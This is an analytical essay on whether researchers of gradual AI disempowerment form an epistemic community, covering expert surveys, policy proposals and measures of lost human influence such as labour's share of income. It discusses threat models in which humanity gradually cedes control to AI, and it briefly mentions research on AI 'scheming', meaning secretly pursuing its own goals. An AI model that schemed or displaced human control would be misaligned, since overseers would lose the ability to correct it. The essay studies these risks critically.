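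Researchers disagree over the same line. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as an accumulation of many small delegations, most of them sensible at the time. On this view, a rule against handing over government would come too late or address the wrong problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is closer to Amodei's view. It places the danger in permanently losing any means to revise what people have delegated, so AI could do a great deal of human work without disempowering anyone, as long as people could still take the work back.

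The executives are not members of the group that studies structural risk, and their quarrel is better evidence about the companies than about the researchers. But the researchers have a similar disagreement among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues hold that people would suffer an enormous loss if they could no longer direct their society's resources, even if they lived as well as before. At the first workshop, Richard Ngo started from the assumption that future beings will differ greatly in power and intelligence. He proposed that they aim for "healthy asymmetric" relations, like those between parents and children. A child may be very happy without being in charge. Someone who cares mainly about welfare could therefore accept Ngo's future and regard much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear as tolerable.

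This disagreement may matter less than it seems, since the arms controllers worked together without agreeing on whether to abolish nuclear weapons. Researchers who disagree about a benevolent handover in the distant future can still agree that a handover should not happen by accident. That is enough of a shared principle to meet Haas's criterion, although it would be harder to maintain if AI systems began to govern some things noticeably better than people do.

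### What would count against the hypothesis

An epistemic community should be able to say what finding would make it change its advice. For gradual disempowerment, most of the obvious findings would not do so. Kulveit and colleagues expect that economic growth may disguise the loss of influence, so growth would not count against the hypothesis. Rising wages would not either, because they include a simplified model in which wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. Regular elections would be weak evidence, since voting could continue after it stopped deciding anything important. They add that some of the harms may be ones people cannot recognise in advance.

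Each of these points is reasonable, but together they are a problem. A minister who hears that prosperity, higher pay and free elections are all compatible with the danger may wonder what would count as evidence against it. The hypothesis also has no date by which it should have come true. Andrew Critch, a researcher who was due to speak at the third workshop, has made a bolder prediction. In 2024 he estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and then die out, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This was in addition to the chance of a more sudden catastrophe. Readers may find the number implausibly high, but they will be able to see over time whether the process he describes is under way.

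In the simulation in Sahoo's paper, institutions lose the human capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes, and within 25 to 35 years if they adopt the usual safeguards, such as ways to contest AI decisions. These estimates follow from his assumptions about how institutions behave, so someone who doubts the assumptions has no reason to accept the estimates.

Parts of the argument are easier to test than the whole. Historians could check whether states that do not need their citizens' taxes treat those citizens worse, after accounting for the states' wealth and earlier form of government. Norway looks like a counterexample, though it was a democracy long before it found oil. Economists could test whether firms that keep people in charge of decisions fall behind firms that do not. If they keep up for years while AI improves, the claim about competition becomes doubtful.

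*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A reversal would be the clearest evidence that a loss was not permanent. If a government handed its benefits system to AI and later took it back, that would show the loss was recoverable in that case at least. A lack of reversals would be inconclusive, because governments might be unable to take anything back or might be satisfied with the arrangement.

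Studies of individual users provide limited evidence about the larger hypothesis. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI systems for signs of "situational disempowerment", for example when someone comes away with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really her own. It links this to the larger hypothesis through competition. If teams of people and AI are more productive than people alone but express values that people alone would not, important work may gradually drift away from what people want. The link is plausible, but millions of harmless conversations would not rule out the larger process, because someone can lose her job to AI without ever having talked to a chatbot.

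The researchers sometimes test each other's claims. At the first workshop, as *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* recounts, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented joint work with Allan Dafoe, who had helped to define structural risk in 2019. They argue that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. A published version, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI spoke next and rebutted their argument, using evolutionary game theory to argue that if there are only two states, they can settle into a stable pattern that preserves their citizens' welfare.

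That exchange is quite close to what Haas had in mind. Anyone who knows the mathematics can check whether Patell's stable pattern exists. It is much harder to tell whether two rival AI powers would resemble the states in his model, and a historian and a game theorist may disagree about whose evidence should count.

The organisers of the post-AGI workshop know that their field is at an early stage. One of them, David Duvenaud, says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that he wishes they had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. Doing so would have shown outsiders "just how undeveloped thinking in this area is in general". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that even for military AI alone, the concept still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it. The paper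 suggests following the same organisations over many years to catch a loss of control before the worst effects.

The group is weakest on validity tests. Its members have respectable methods from several disciplines but do not yet agree on which results would settle an argument.

### Many proposals, few in common

There is no shortage of ideas about what to do. The main ones differ in what they ask of governments and in how they might go wrong:

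| Proposal | Who makes it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI systems may own | Kulveit and colleagues | The more such rules cost, the more firms and countries gain by evading them |
| Tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise human work | Kulveit and colleagues | People may come to depend on a state that does not need them |
| Make democratic processes faster and more representative | Kulveit and colleagues | Voters may already have absorbed harmful ideas that AI helped to spread |
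| Give people AI delegates that argue for their interests | Kulveit and colleagues | People have to trust a machine to represent them |
| Guarantee budgets for long-term planning and reserve some major decisions for slow human deliberation | Sahoo | It is wasteful by design, as Sahoo accepts |
| Restrict corporate political speech and flows of capital, so that power in one area cannot buy power in another | Sahoo | Powerful companies would fight it |
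| Fill the internet with examples of AI acting on good values, so that later models learn from them | Jacob Steinhardt, at the first workshop | Well-behaved AI can still replace people |

Some of these proposals conflict. Kulveit and colleagues want democracy to speed up to keep pace with AI, while Sahoo wants important decisions to stay slow so that people remain capable of making them. It would be hard to limit AI's role in politics while giving every citizen an AI delegate. At the first workshop, Beatrice Erkers described one future in which countries coordinate to restrict AI that acts independently, and another in which many groups develop technology without central control. The third workshop's programme listed David Krueger, a co-author of the 2025 paper, on the mechanics of pausing AGI, and Seb Krier on "Coasian bargaining at scale". The economist Ronald Coase showed that people can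 often settle a conflict by paying one another if negotiating is cheap enough, and capable AI might make it very cheap. A minister could fund research into both ideas but would not learn from them whether to slow AI down or use more of it.

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, and they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud describes the best available plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He also worried that holding a workshop would give the impression that experts had the problem under control.

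Such honesty should make their other claims more believable, but it leaves them without much of a policy aim in Haas's sense. They want people to keep their influence, but unlike the ozone scientists, they have no single rule they all want governments to adopt. The group agrees most clearly on a research agenda. Kulveit and colleagues want to know how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, whether there are thresholds beyond which influence becomes very hard to recover, and how to judge whether a remedy works. Governments could afford to fund all of this research without committing themselves to any policy.

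One practical proposal, to keep some decisions under human control, has support from more than one side. Kulveit and colleagues want the law to require human oversight of critical decisions, and Sahoo wants AI to make no recommendations at all on some decisions. A legislature could start with a single case, as Molina and Rowland did with spray cans. It could, for example, require a human judge to decide every prison sentence without first seeing an AI system's advice.

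## Who counts as an expert on structural AI risk

It is not obvious which experts a legislature should call when it considers a rule about judges and AI advice. A computer scientist could explain how the system arrives at a recommendation, and a psychologist could say how often people overrule a machine. But gradual disempowerment is about what happens to a state after thousands of decisions made with AI advice, and neither has any training in that.

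No degree, licence or professional body certifies competence in structural AI risk. Kulveit and colleagues name seven fields that the subject needs, and a scholar can be eminent in one without being trained in the rest. Expertise was easier to recognise in atmospheric chemistry. In 1974, a congressman who could not follow the reactions Molina and Rowland described could still see that they were university chemists writing about chemistry, and anyone who wanted to refute them needed a chemist.

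Even AI safety, an older and much larger field, is hard to delimit. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared it with AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination by AI systems. They could define AI ethics by the proceedings of its two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took an earlier collection of papers and added work from 35 organisations and some individual researchers, which meant identifying experts largely by where they worked.

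### What AI researchers answer when asked

People who build AI are the closest thing the subject has to a recognised profession, so surveys of their opinions attract attention. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Sandle took this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

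The result is striking but hard to turn into advice. "Slowing or stopping" could cover both a researcher who wants companies to test for another month and one who wants a worldwide ban. Worried people may also be more willing to answer a questionnaire about AI, so the figure deserves more weight if most of those invited replied.

In an earlier survey, four in ten AI researchers said that developers should not build AI as quickly as possible, while 29 percent said they should (Tech Brew, 2025). The difference between that four in ten and the more than half in the later survey does not show a trend, because someone content with the present pace could object to the maximum speed without wanting anyone to slow down.

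Wording matters even more when the subject is human extinction. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. The median answer was a 5 percent chance for three of the wordings and 10 percent for the fourth.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about AI catastrophe promotes the idea. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was among those who disliked the survey's focus on existential risk. Respondents gave similar answers to all four wordings of the question, which is good evidence against the view that a single odd phrase produced the number. It answers Dietterich's objection less well, because all four wordings direct the respondent's attention to catastrophe.

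A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and came to a very different conclusion. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about this threat. Both surveys could be accurate, since a researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance when asked for a number may never mention it when asked what worries her about AI.

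None of this shows how many AI researchers accept the structural hypothesis. One of the 2023 questions asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The answers don't distinguish respondents who imagined an AI system seizing power from those who imagined the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. To measure support for the hypothesis, a survey would have to ask about causes, such as whether governments would serve citizens less well if they no longer needed citizens' taxes. Machine learning researchers probably don't know more about that than other educated people do.

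Forecasters also disagree mostly about how society will respond to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's population, and some expected earlier, smaller disasters to prompt protective rules in time. That expectation resembles Jedlička's argument that societies push back. Knowing how to train a model is little help in settling this disagreement.

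### Other ways to choose the experts

AI company employees have a different claim to be heard because they see the pressures on their employers from inside. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That is a structural claim in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, and the signatories are well placed to make it, at least about companies. But they chose to sign, so the count doesn't measure how many colleagues disagreed.

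Other studies use the word "expert" more broadly. The 272 experts in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) came from industry, universities, government and "the community". Researchers at Queensland and MIT ran a Delphi study, in which participants usually see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. According to MIT Sloan, the experts put catastrophic risks from AI far above the levels that safety standards normally tolerate. The examples included harm from centralised power, so the study covered at least some structural concerns. A Delphi study can bring out good arguments, but participants may also move towards the majority view simply because most others hold it.

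Foreign policy specialists also have a reasonable claim to expertise, since much of structural risk concerns competition between states. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 of them about AI in 2035. They agreed on little except that governance is failing. More than 80 percent expected governance to be fragmented, and only 5 percent thought that domestic institutions such as courts and regulators would keep up with AI. A minister could learn from the survey that the problem is serious, but not what to do about it, because people can agree that courts will fall behind while blaming different things.

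### Safety researchers and ethicists

The best-known quarrel over expertise is between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. In the crudest version, ethicists accuse safety researchers of worrying about science fiction while real people suffer, and safety researchers accuse ethicists of ignoring the largest danger. The two communities also compete for money and public attention.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for shared problems in 3,550 papers, split almost evenly between AI ethics and AI safety. They grouped papers with similar terms using software, then classified the risks and remedies discussed in them. The ethics papers were mostly about injustice and harms that have already happened, while the safety papers mostly anticipated risks from capabilities that AI systems may develop. Researchers in both fields were concerned about transparency, reproducibility, and weak governance.

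The overlap may be smaller than it looks, because the analysis used only titles and abstracts, and researchers can use the same word differently. Even members of the same committee could take some time to notice this. A safety researcher might use "transparency" to mean seeing how a model works internally, while an ethicist might use it to mean making a company disclose whose data it used.

Structural risk research overlaps with both AI safety and AI ethics but doesn't fit fully within either. Its researchers anticipate harms that mostly haven't happened yet, as safety researchers do, but they look for the causes in institutions and power, where ethicists have more experience. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, for example, is that the harms ethicists study could build up to the collapse that safety researchers fear.

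She and Gyevnár describe four ways the fields can deal with each other: open hostility, refusing to discuss their differences, working side by side with little contact, and "critical bridging", which means disagreeing openly while working together on shared problems. They prefer bridging, and warn that when the fields merely work side by side, subjects that lie between them can be neglected. For example, if one team studies fairness and another studies the behaviour of models, probably nobody is studying what happens to a state that uses fair, well-behaved models for everything.

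### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject many of the assumptions that AI safety researchers start from. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades. It distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the time people and organisations take to adopt those products. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around them.

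This argument is mainly about adoption, so rapid progress in AI does not refute it. A better objection is that capable AI might speed up its own adoption by rewriting a company's old software or retraining its staff, which electric motors could not do. Kulveit and colleagues would add that those who wait to adopt AI fall behind their competitors.

Narayanan and Kapoor list inequality, concentrated power and democratic backsliding among the risks of AI, and argue that these deserve more attention if AI is a normal technology. A minister who consulted both them and Kulveit and colleagues would therefore hear some of the same concerns. The two groups mainly disagree about whether the usual means of control, such as regulation, liability and the caution of organisations, will keep people in charge or will weaken as institutions stop needing people. If change is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor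 expect, there will be time to see which group is right.

### Economists and the effects on work

The argument about gradual disempowerment depends on AI replacing most human labour, and economists are the recognised experts on labour. Many of them expect much smaller effects than AI researchers do. Daron Acemoglu of MIT gave an influential low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would affect within ten years by the average saving on that work:

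0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Productivity would therefore rise by about 0.66 percent over the decade. In May 2025, by contrast, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

AI researchers who think Acemoglu's result is far too low would mainly dispute his inputs, especially the 4.6 percent. If AI affected half of all work and saved 40 percent of its cost, the same multiplication would give 20 percent, although the formula is an approximation for small changes and would no longer be reliable. AI researchers are the people to ask how much work AI will be able to do. Economists are the people to ask whether firms will find it worth paying for and what the displaced workers will do next, and both groups tend to be confident about their own questions but to guess at the other's.

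Economists also disagree with one another. Anton Korinek, who was on the programme of the San Diego workshop, has modelled scenarios in which wages collapse once machines can do nearly everything. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) compared the professions more systematically, tracking the forecasts of 69 leading economists and 52 AI industry and policy experts between October 2025 and February 2026. The study also included 401 members of the public and 38 people with a record of very accurate forecasts.

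Those 38 forecasters suggest another way to recognise an expert, by past accuracy instead of qualifications. This suits a subject that doesn't belong to any one discipline, but it works best for questions that resolve within a few years. Someone can build a record by predicting next year's unemployment rate, but nobody has a record of predicting whether a state will remain accountable to its citizens once it no longer needs them.

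### The charge of insularity

Some outsiders distrust AI safety research because so much of it happens among friends. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community that has built its own training programmes, sources of funding and places to publish, partly because universities were slow and long regarded the subject as fringe. Many researchers post their work on the forum LessWrong. Newcomers can join its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, only after winning the trust of existing members, even if they work on AI alignment professionally.

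There are good reasons for some of this. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science can also be poor, and some overworked reviewers have used ChatGPT to do their reviews. A researcher who expects a disaster within a few years may reasonably decide not to wait for peer review.

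Insular researchers can repeat work or mislead each other. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep rediscovering known methods. Other critics compare research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts some fifty years ago to teach apes language, when researchers wanted to believe in the apes' abilities and read too much into what they did. These critics take scheming seriously and want better evidence for it. Criticism from the magazine Transformer is more credible because its main funder is a large donor to AI safety.

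Transformer's interviewees included David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal and a co-author of the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. In 2023 he listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write papers for those venues, and were too busy.

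The charge applies less clearly to the small group around that paper. Its workshops have drawn speakers from several disciplines, and Patell's rebuttal of MacInnes was the kind of criticism that closed circles tend to lack. But people who accept an invitation to a workshop on life after AGI already take the question seriously. Historians with no ties to the group need to check its claims about oil states and the English aristocracy.

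### A code of conduct and a call for consensus

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a code of eight principles to remedy weak checking, with a scoring scheme that publishers, funders and laboratories could use. Researchers would have to document their claims well enough for outsiders to inspect and challenge them, but a scale of disclosure would let researchers keep dangerous or commercially confidential details from the public.

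Navaie tested part of his diagnosis on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported how a system behaved in the worst case or under attack. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim.

Ten papers are very few, and Navaie classified them alone. With no successes in *n* papers, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval he used is

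1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 13.84 ≈ 27.8 percent.

So the practice might still occur in about a quarter of alignment papers, assuming that the ten papers are typical and that he judged them correctly. That would not be impressive. He is now studying a larger sample with a second person to classify the papers.

All ten papers came from technical areas, such as training models on human feedback, where a second laboratory can rerun an experiment. Historical claims about structural risk can't be tested this way, because no one can rerun the industrial revolution to see whether the aristocracy keeps its power. The closest equivalent would be to state in advance which historical cases would count against a claim and let someone unsympathetic to it examine them. Navaie also recognizes that whoever adopts the code first takes on extra work while rivals publish faster, so he wants institutions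 to introduce it together.

Another proposal is for governments to help experts agree. In July 2025, twenty scholars published an article on evidence-based AI policy in *Science*. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, says in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that governments should do more than wait for good evidence. They could push companies to disclose how they reduce risks and to let outsiders test models before release, and they could protect independent testers who act in good faith. He also wants policymakers to help form a scientific consensus, though he expects this to be difficult because of the "striking divides in the AI community on core issues".

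The scholars came from different sides of those divides. They included Narayanan and Dawn Song, and Song later wrote in support of *Pacing the Frontier*. Although they disagreed about how dangerous AI is, they evidently agreed on how to find out.

In Haas's theory, experts normally agree first and officials then consult them. When a government instead helps create that agreement, it also influences who takes part and which questions they discuss. Delay is also a danger, and Bommasani acknowledges that people have used demands for evidence to hold up regulation, as DuPont did when it asked Congress for two or three more years.

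Researchers have had some success in agreeing on what to study, though it is much easier to agree on how to test a model than on how to distribute power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises safety research priorities on which AI researchers around the world agree. Its conclusion acknowledges that better tools for managing risk do little by themselves to spread the benefits of AI fairly or to check power, which are close to the central concerns of structural risk.

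### Why a disputed field can still produce influential experts

In Haas's figure, a group with a disputed knowledge base is an interest group. Almost everything about the future effects of AI is disputed, so it may seem that structural risk researchers cannot become an epistemic community. Officials who notice the disagreements could treat each side as another lobby.

This argument is wrong because an epistemic community can be one group within a divided field. Haas's own example was the Keynesians within economics. Keynes published his *General Theory* in 1936, arguing that an economy could get stuck with mass unemployment and that government spending could fix this. Prominent economists, including Friedrich Hayek, rejected his approach. Yet by 1939 Lauchlin Currie, an economist with similar views, was advising President Roosevelt in the White House, and in 1944 the British government accepted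 responsibility for maintaining high employment. The Keynesians needed agreement among themselves and access to officials, but they didn't need the rest of their profession to agree with them.

Adler's arms controllers were also divided into factions that agreed on a few essentials. The knowledge base in Haas's figure is therefore the one that the group's own members accept. Structural risk researchers can advise a government without first convincing Narayanan, Acemoglu and the machine learning profession.

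The Keynesians had advantages that structural AI risk researchers lack. Even officials who thought Keynes was a bad economist recognised him as an economist, so they disputed his theory rather than his standing. The Depression had also discredited much of his opponents' advice, and his followers could tell a finance minister specifically to spend more when unemployment was high. Structural risk researchers are weaker in both recognition and advice, but they could improve both without winning every argument. For example, a joint paper by a labour economist, a historian of the state and a machine learning researcher would be harder to dismiss as amateur work than a paper by any one of them.

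Experts who gain influence as a faction can lose it when a government turns to another faction. When inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, which simple Keynesian models had not led officials to expect, politicians turned to the monetarists, economists who put control of the money supply first. Politicians can also switch for convenience. Those who don't want to act on warnings about disempowerment can already find respected experts who will say that AI is a normal technology, and may quote them without mentioning what they wrote about concentrated power.

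## Why there is no agreed measure of lost human influence

Politicians would find it harder to pick the most convenient expert if all the experts accepted the same number. Central bankers have such a number in the inflation rate. Britain's statistics office publishes it every month, and economists who disagree about much else broadly accept it. The Bank of England's interest rates affect inflation, and if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2 percent target, the Bank's governor has to write to the finance minister to explain why.

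An indicator of lost human influence would need the same four features. Someone would have to measure it repeatedly, and people who disagree about AI would have to accept the results. It would have to respond to AI displacing people and to little else. Governments would also have to agree in advance on the level that would make them act. The ozone negotiators had a common unit for the damage each chemical does, but nobody has a similar unit for influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and its role in corporate decisions, culture and lawmaking. As EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* notes, they leave open where to set the thresholds for action.

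### What the existing numbers track

The most carefully defined candidate is probably the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its largely software tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

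A time horizon measures what AI can do, whether or not people allow it to. No one knows how much influence people lose when a time horizon doubles.

Anthropic measures something closer to a transfer of work. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and only the company has the underlying data.

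Surveys of AI use cover far more people. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily. Gallup can repeat the survey every quarter, and few people would dispute the result. But a nurse who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts the same as a loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends.

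Missing jobs are closer to the loss of bargaining power that the theory predicts. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) covers a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report lists AI as a possible cause. The estimate depends on the old trend being a good guide. If companies were already hiring more office staff than they needed, some of those jobs would never have existed anyway.

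None of these figures covers people's judgement, which studies of users who defer to chatbots try to examine. Researchers could repeat *Who's in Charge?* every year on new conversations, and a steady rise in distorted beliefs would be worrying. Some cases would still be hard to interpret, because someone who takes a chatbot's advice may be surrendering her judgement or may have correctly judged that the advice was good.

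### One fall in labour's share, three explanations

Labour's share of national income, the part that employees receive as pay and benefits, is the best-known candidate. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), it fell to 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. This year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The share was 51.4 percent a year earlier and 58 percent in 1980, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026).

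The fall in workers' share of income fits at least three explanations, though someone who believes in gradual disempowerment could take it as early confirmation. In a hypothetical economy with an income of $1,000, workers receive $514.

If AI displaces workers, firms produce as much as before with fewer staff and keep the savings. Suppose pay falls by $18 and profits rise by $18:

496 / 1,000 = 49.6 percent.

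In a data-centre boom, nobody has to lose a job or take a pay cut. Suppose the owners of data centres and chip companies earn an extra $36 and none of it goes to workers:

514 / 1,036 ≈ 49.6 percent.

The third explanation is a trend older than AI, in which pay grows more slowly than output. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein, who blogs as econjared, gives a simple equation:

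change in labour's share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity.

Productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If real hourly pay had risen 1 percent, labour's share would have shrunk by 1.1 percent, from 51.4 percent to about 50.8 percent. For the share to fall to 49.6 percent, real hourly pay would have had to drop by about 1.4 percent. These estimates are rough because the productivity figure leaves out farms and government. Weak unions, dominant firms or older kinds of automation could also produce such a gap between productivity and pay without AI.

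All three explanations work on paper. At the scale of the US economy, each has trouble accounting for the whole fall by itself.

National income is about $32 trillion a year, so a fall of 1.8 percentage points is about $580 billion. If each of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs would have cost an employer $100,000 in pay and benefits, they would account for $150 billion, or roughly a quarter of the fall. That assumes AI caused all of the missing jobs and that the gap opened within a single year, which it did not. But AI may also hold down the pay of people who still have jobs, which a count of missing jobs would not include.

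The boom explanation requires about $1.2 trillion of extra income that goes to someone other than workers. Fortune (2026) reports that US imports of large computers, mostly servers for AI, reached an annual pace of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Buying an imported server adds nothing to GDP, because statisticians add it as investment and subtract it as an import. The server affects GDP once it starts earning money. If $450 billion of servers wear out evenly over five years, they add $90 billion a year to depreciation, which counts as gross income although nobody receives it. If the servers earn enough to cover this cost, labour's share falls by only about 0.14 points.

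Profits would have to account for the rest. They did grow quickly. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that they rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the second. But these figures cover all US companies, not just those that sell chips or computing power.

The older trend could produce a further 1.8-point fall sooner than its average rate suggests, because the decline has come in steps. Labour's share fell by 6.6 points in the 45 years to 2025, and at that average rate another 1.8 points would take about twelve years. In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York use a different measure, which stayed near 63 percent for most of the post-war period, began a sustained decline in the early 2000s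 and dropped sharply during the financial crisis. After the pandemic it fell again, to 1.6 points below its earlier level, a fall they found similar to those after previous recessions.

They also checked whether the economy had shifted towards industries that employ few people, and found little or no shift. Between 2019 and 2024 the decline came entirely from within industries, for instance from shops paying out less of what they earned. This counts against the data-centre explanation for those years but does not rule it out for 2026, because the comparison ends before the latest surge in server imports.

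To tell the explanations apart, economists would need more detailed data:

| Data | If AI is displacing workers | If it is a data-centre boom | If it is the older trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share by industry | Falls most where firms use AI most | Falls mainly because chip, cloud and data-centre companies grow | Falls in many industries, including those that hardly use AI |
| Hiring and pay by occupation | Weaken in jobs that AI can do, compared with similar jobs it can't | Change little outside construction and engineering | Stay weak across many occupations |
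| Output per hour | Jumps in firms that cut staff | Jumps mainly in the companies that run the servers | Grows at its usual pace |
| Other countries | Labour's share falls wherever firms adopt AI | Falls mainly in countries that host the data centres or own the AI companies | Falls even in countries that use little AI |

The most useful data would follow individual firms, recording when each began using AI and what then happened to its hiring, pay and profits. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether AI caused the changes, since a firm already planning to cut staff may buy AI for that reason. Productivity growth of 2.1 percent is close to the post-war average, which suggests that AI has not yet displaced workers on a very large scale. The older trend is the best-supported explanation for the fall up to 2024. AI's contribution to the drop since then is unknown.

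### A number that everyone can dispute

Experts also disagree about whether labour's share has fallen at all. The economist Joel Prakken argues that it has not declined since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 "when correctly measured". One of his corrections is for customs duties, which have risen steeply. Customs duties are part of gross domestic income but go to neither workers nor owners, so raising them lowers labour's share even if nobody's pay changes.

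In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, object to headlines such as Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Workers received 50.4 cents of every dollar of gross income in the second quarter of 2026. Owners received much less than the other half, because nearly 17 cents was depreciation and about 10 cents went to taxes on companies and sales. Without depreciation and these taxes, labour's share was 68.3 percent. It was about 75 percent in the 1970s, but only about 69 percent in the late 1940s.

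The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses another method, which covers only businesses outside farming and requires an estimate of how much of a self-employed person's income is a wage. BLS's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports the result. A politician can therefore cite a respectable source for saying either that labour's share is the lowest on record or that it is about what it was under President Truman.

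Tax law also complicates the measure. Bernstein cites research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who found that about a third of the decline since 2000 came from business owners relabelling their earnings as profit to save tax. The technology think tank ITIF points instead to housing. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68 percent while rental income grew by 92 percent, partly because the national accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would receive if they let their homes. ITIF blames this on too little house-building.

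Most of these corrections are reasonable, and none refutes the worry about AI. DiSalvo and York themselves find that owners' share of net income has risen from 17 percent in 2000 to 22.6 percent, although the biggest jump came in 2020 and 2021, before the current AI tools. But people can't settle an argument with an indicator when they each have their own version of it.

Labour's share of income also covers only one source of influence. A stable share would not be reassuring either, since Kulveit and colleagues think wages could rise for years before they collapse.

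### Using AI without losing control

Figures on AI use have a more basic flaw. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on an online forum, points out that most proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, programmers who have AI write all their code may still decide what the programs do, and many people would consider this a great success.

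An adoption survey would give the same score to benefits offices in Leeds and Bristol if both used AI in 90 percent of their cases. But caseworkers in Leeds might read each recommendation, overrule some of them and be able to explain why, while those in Bristol quickly approve them all.

The post suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews and field studies of people who use AI in a particular job. It also proposes testing for rubber-stamping by slipping in cases that a reviewer ought to reject. If the Leeds and Bristol offices each received 20 bad recommendations, and Leeds caught 17 while Bristol caught 3, the difference would be obvious. One reply points out that the test mainly finds the mistakes its designers thought of. An official may also notice an error but let it pass because she fears being held liable if she overrules the machine. An interview might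 reveal this if the official trusted the interviewer.

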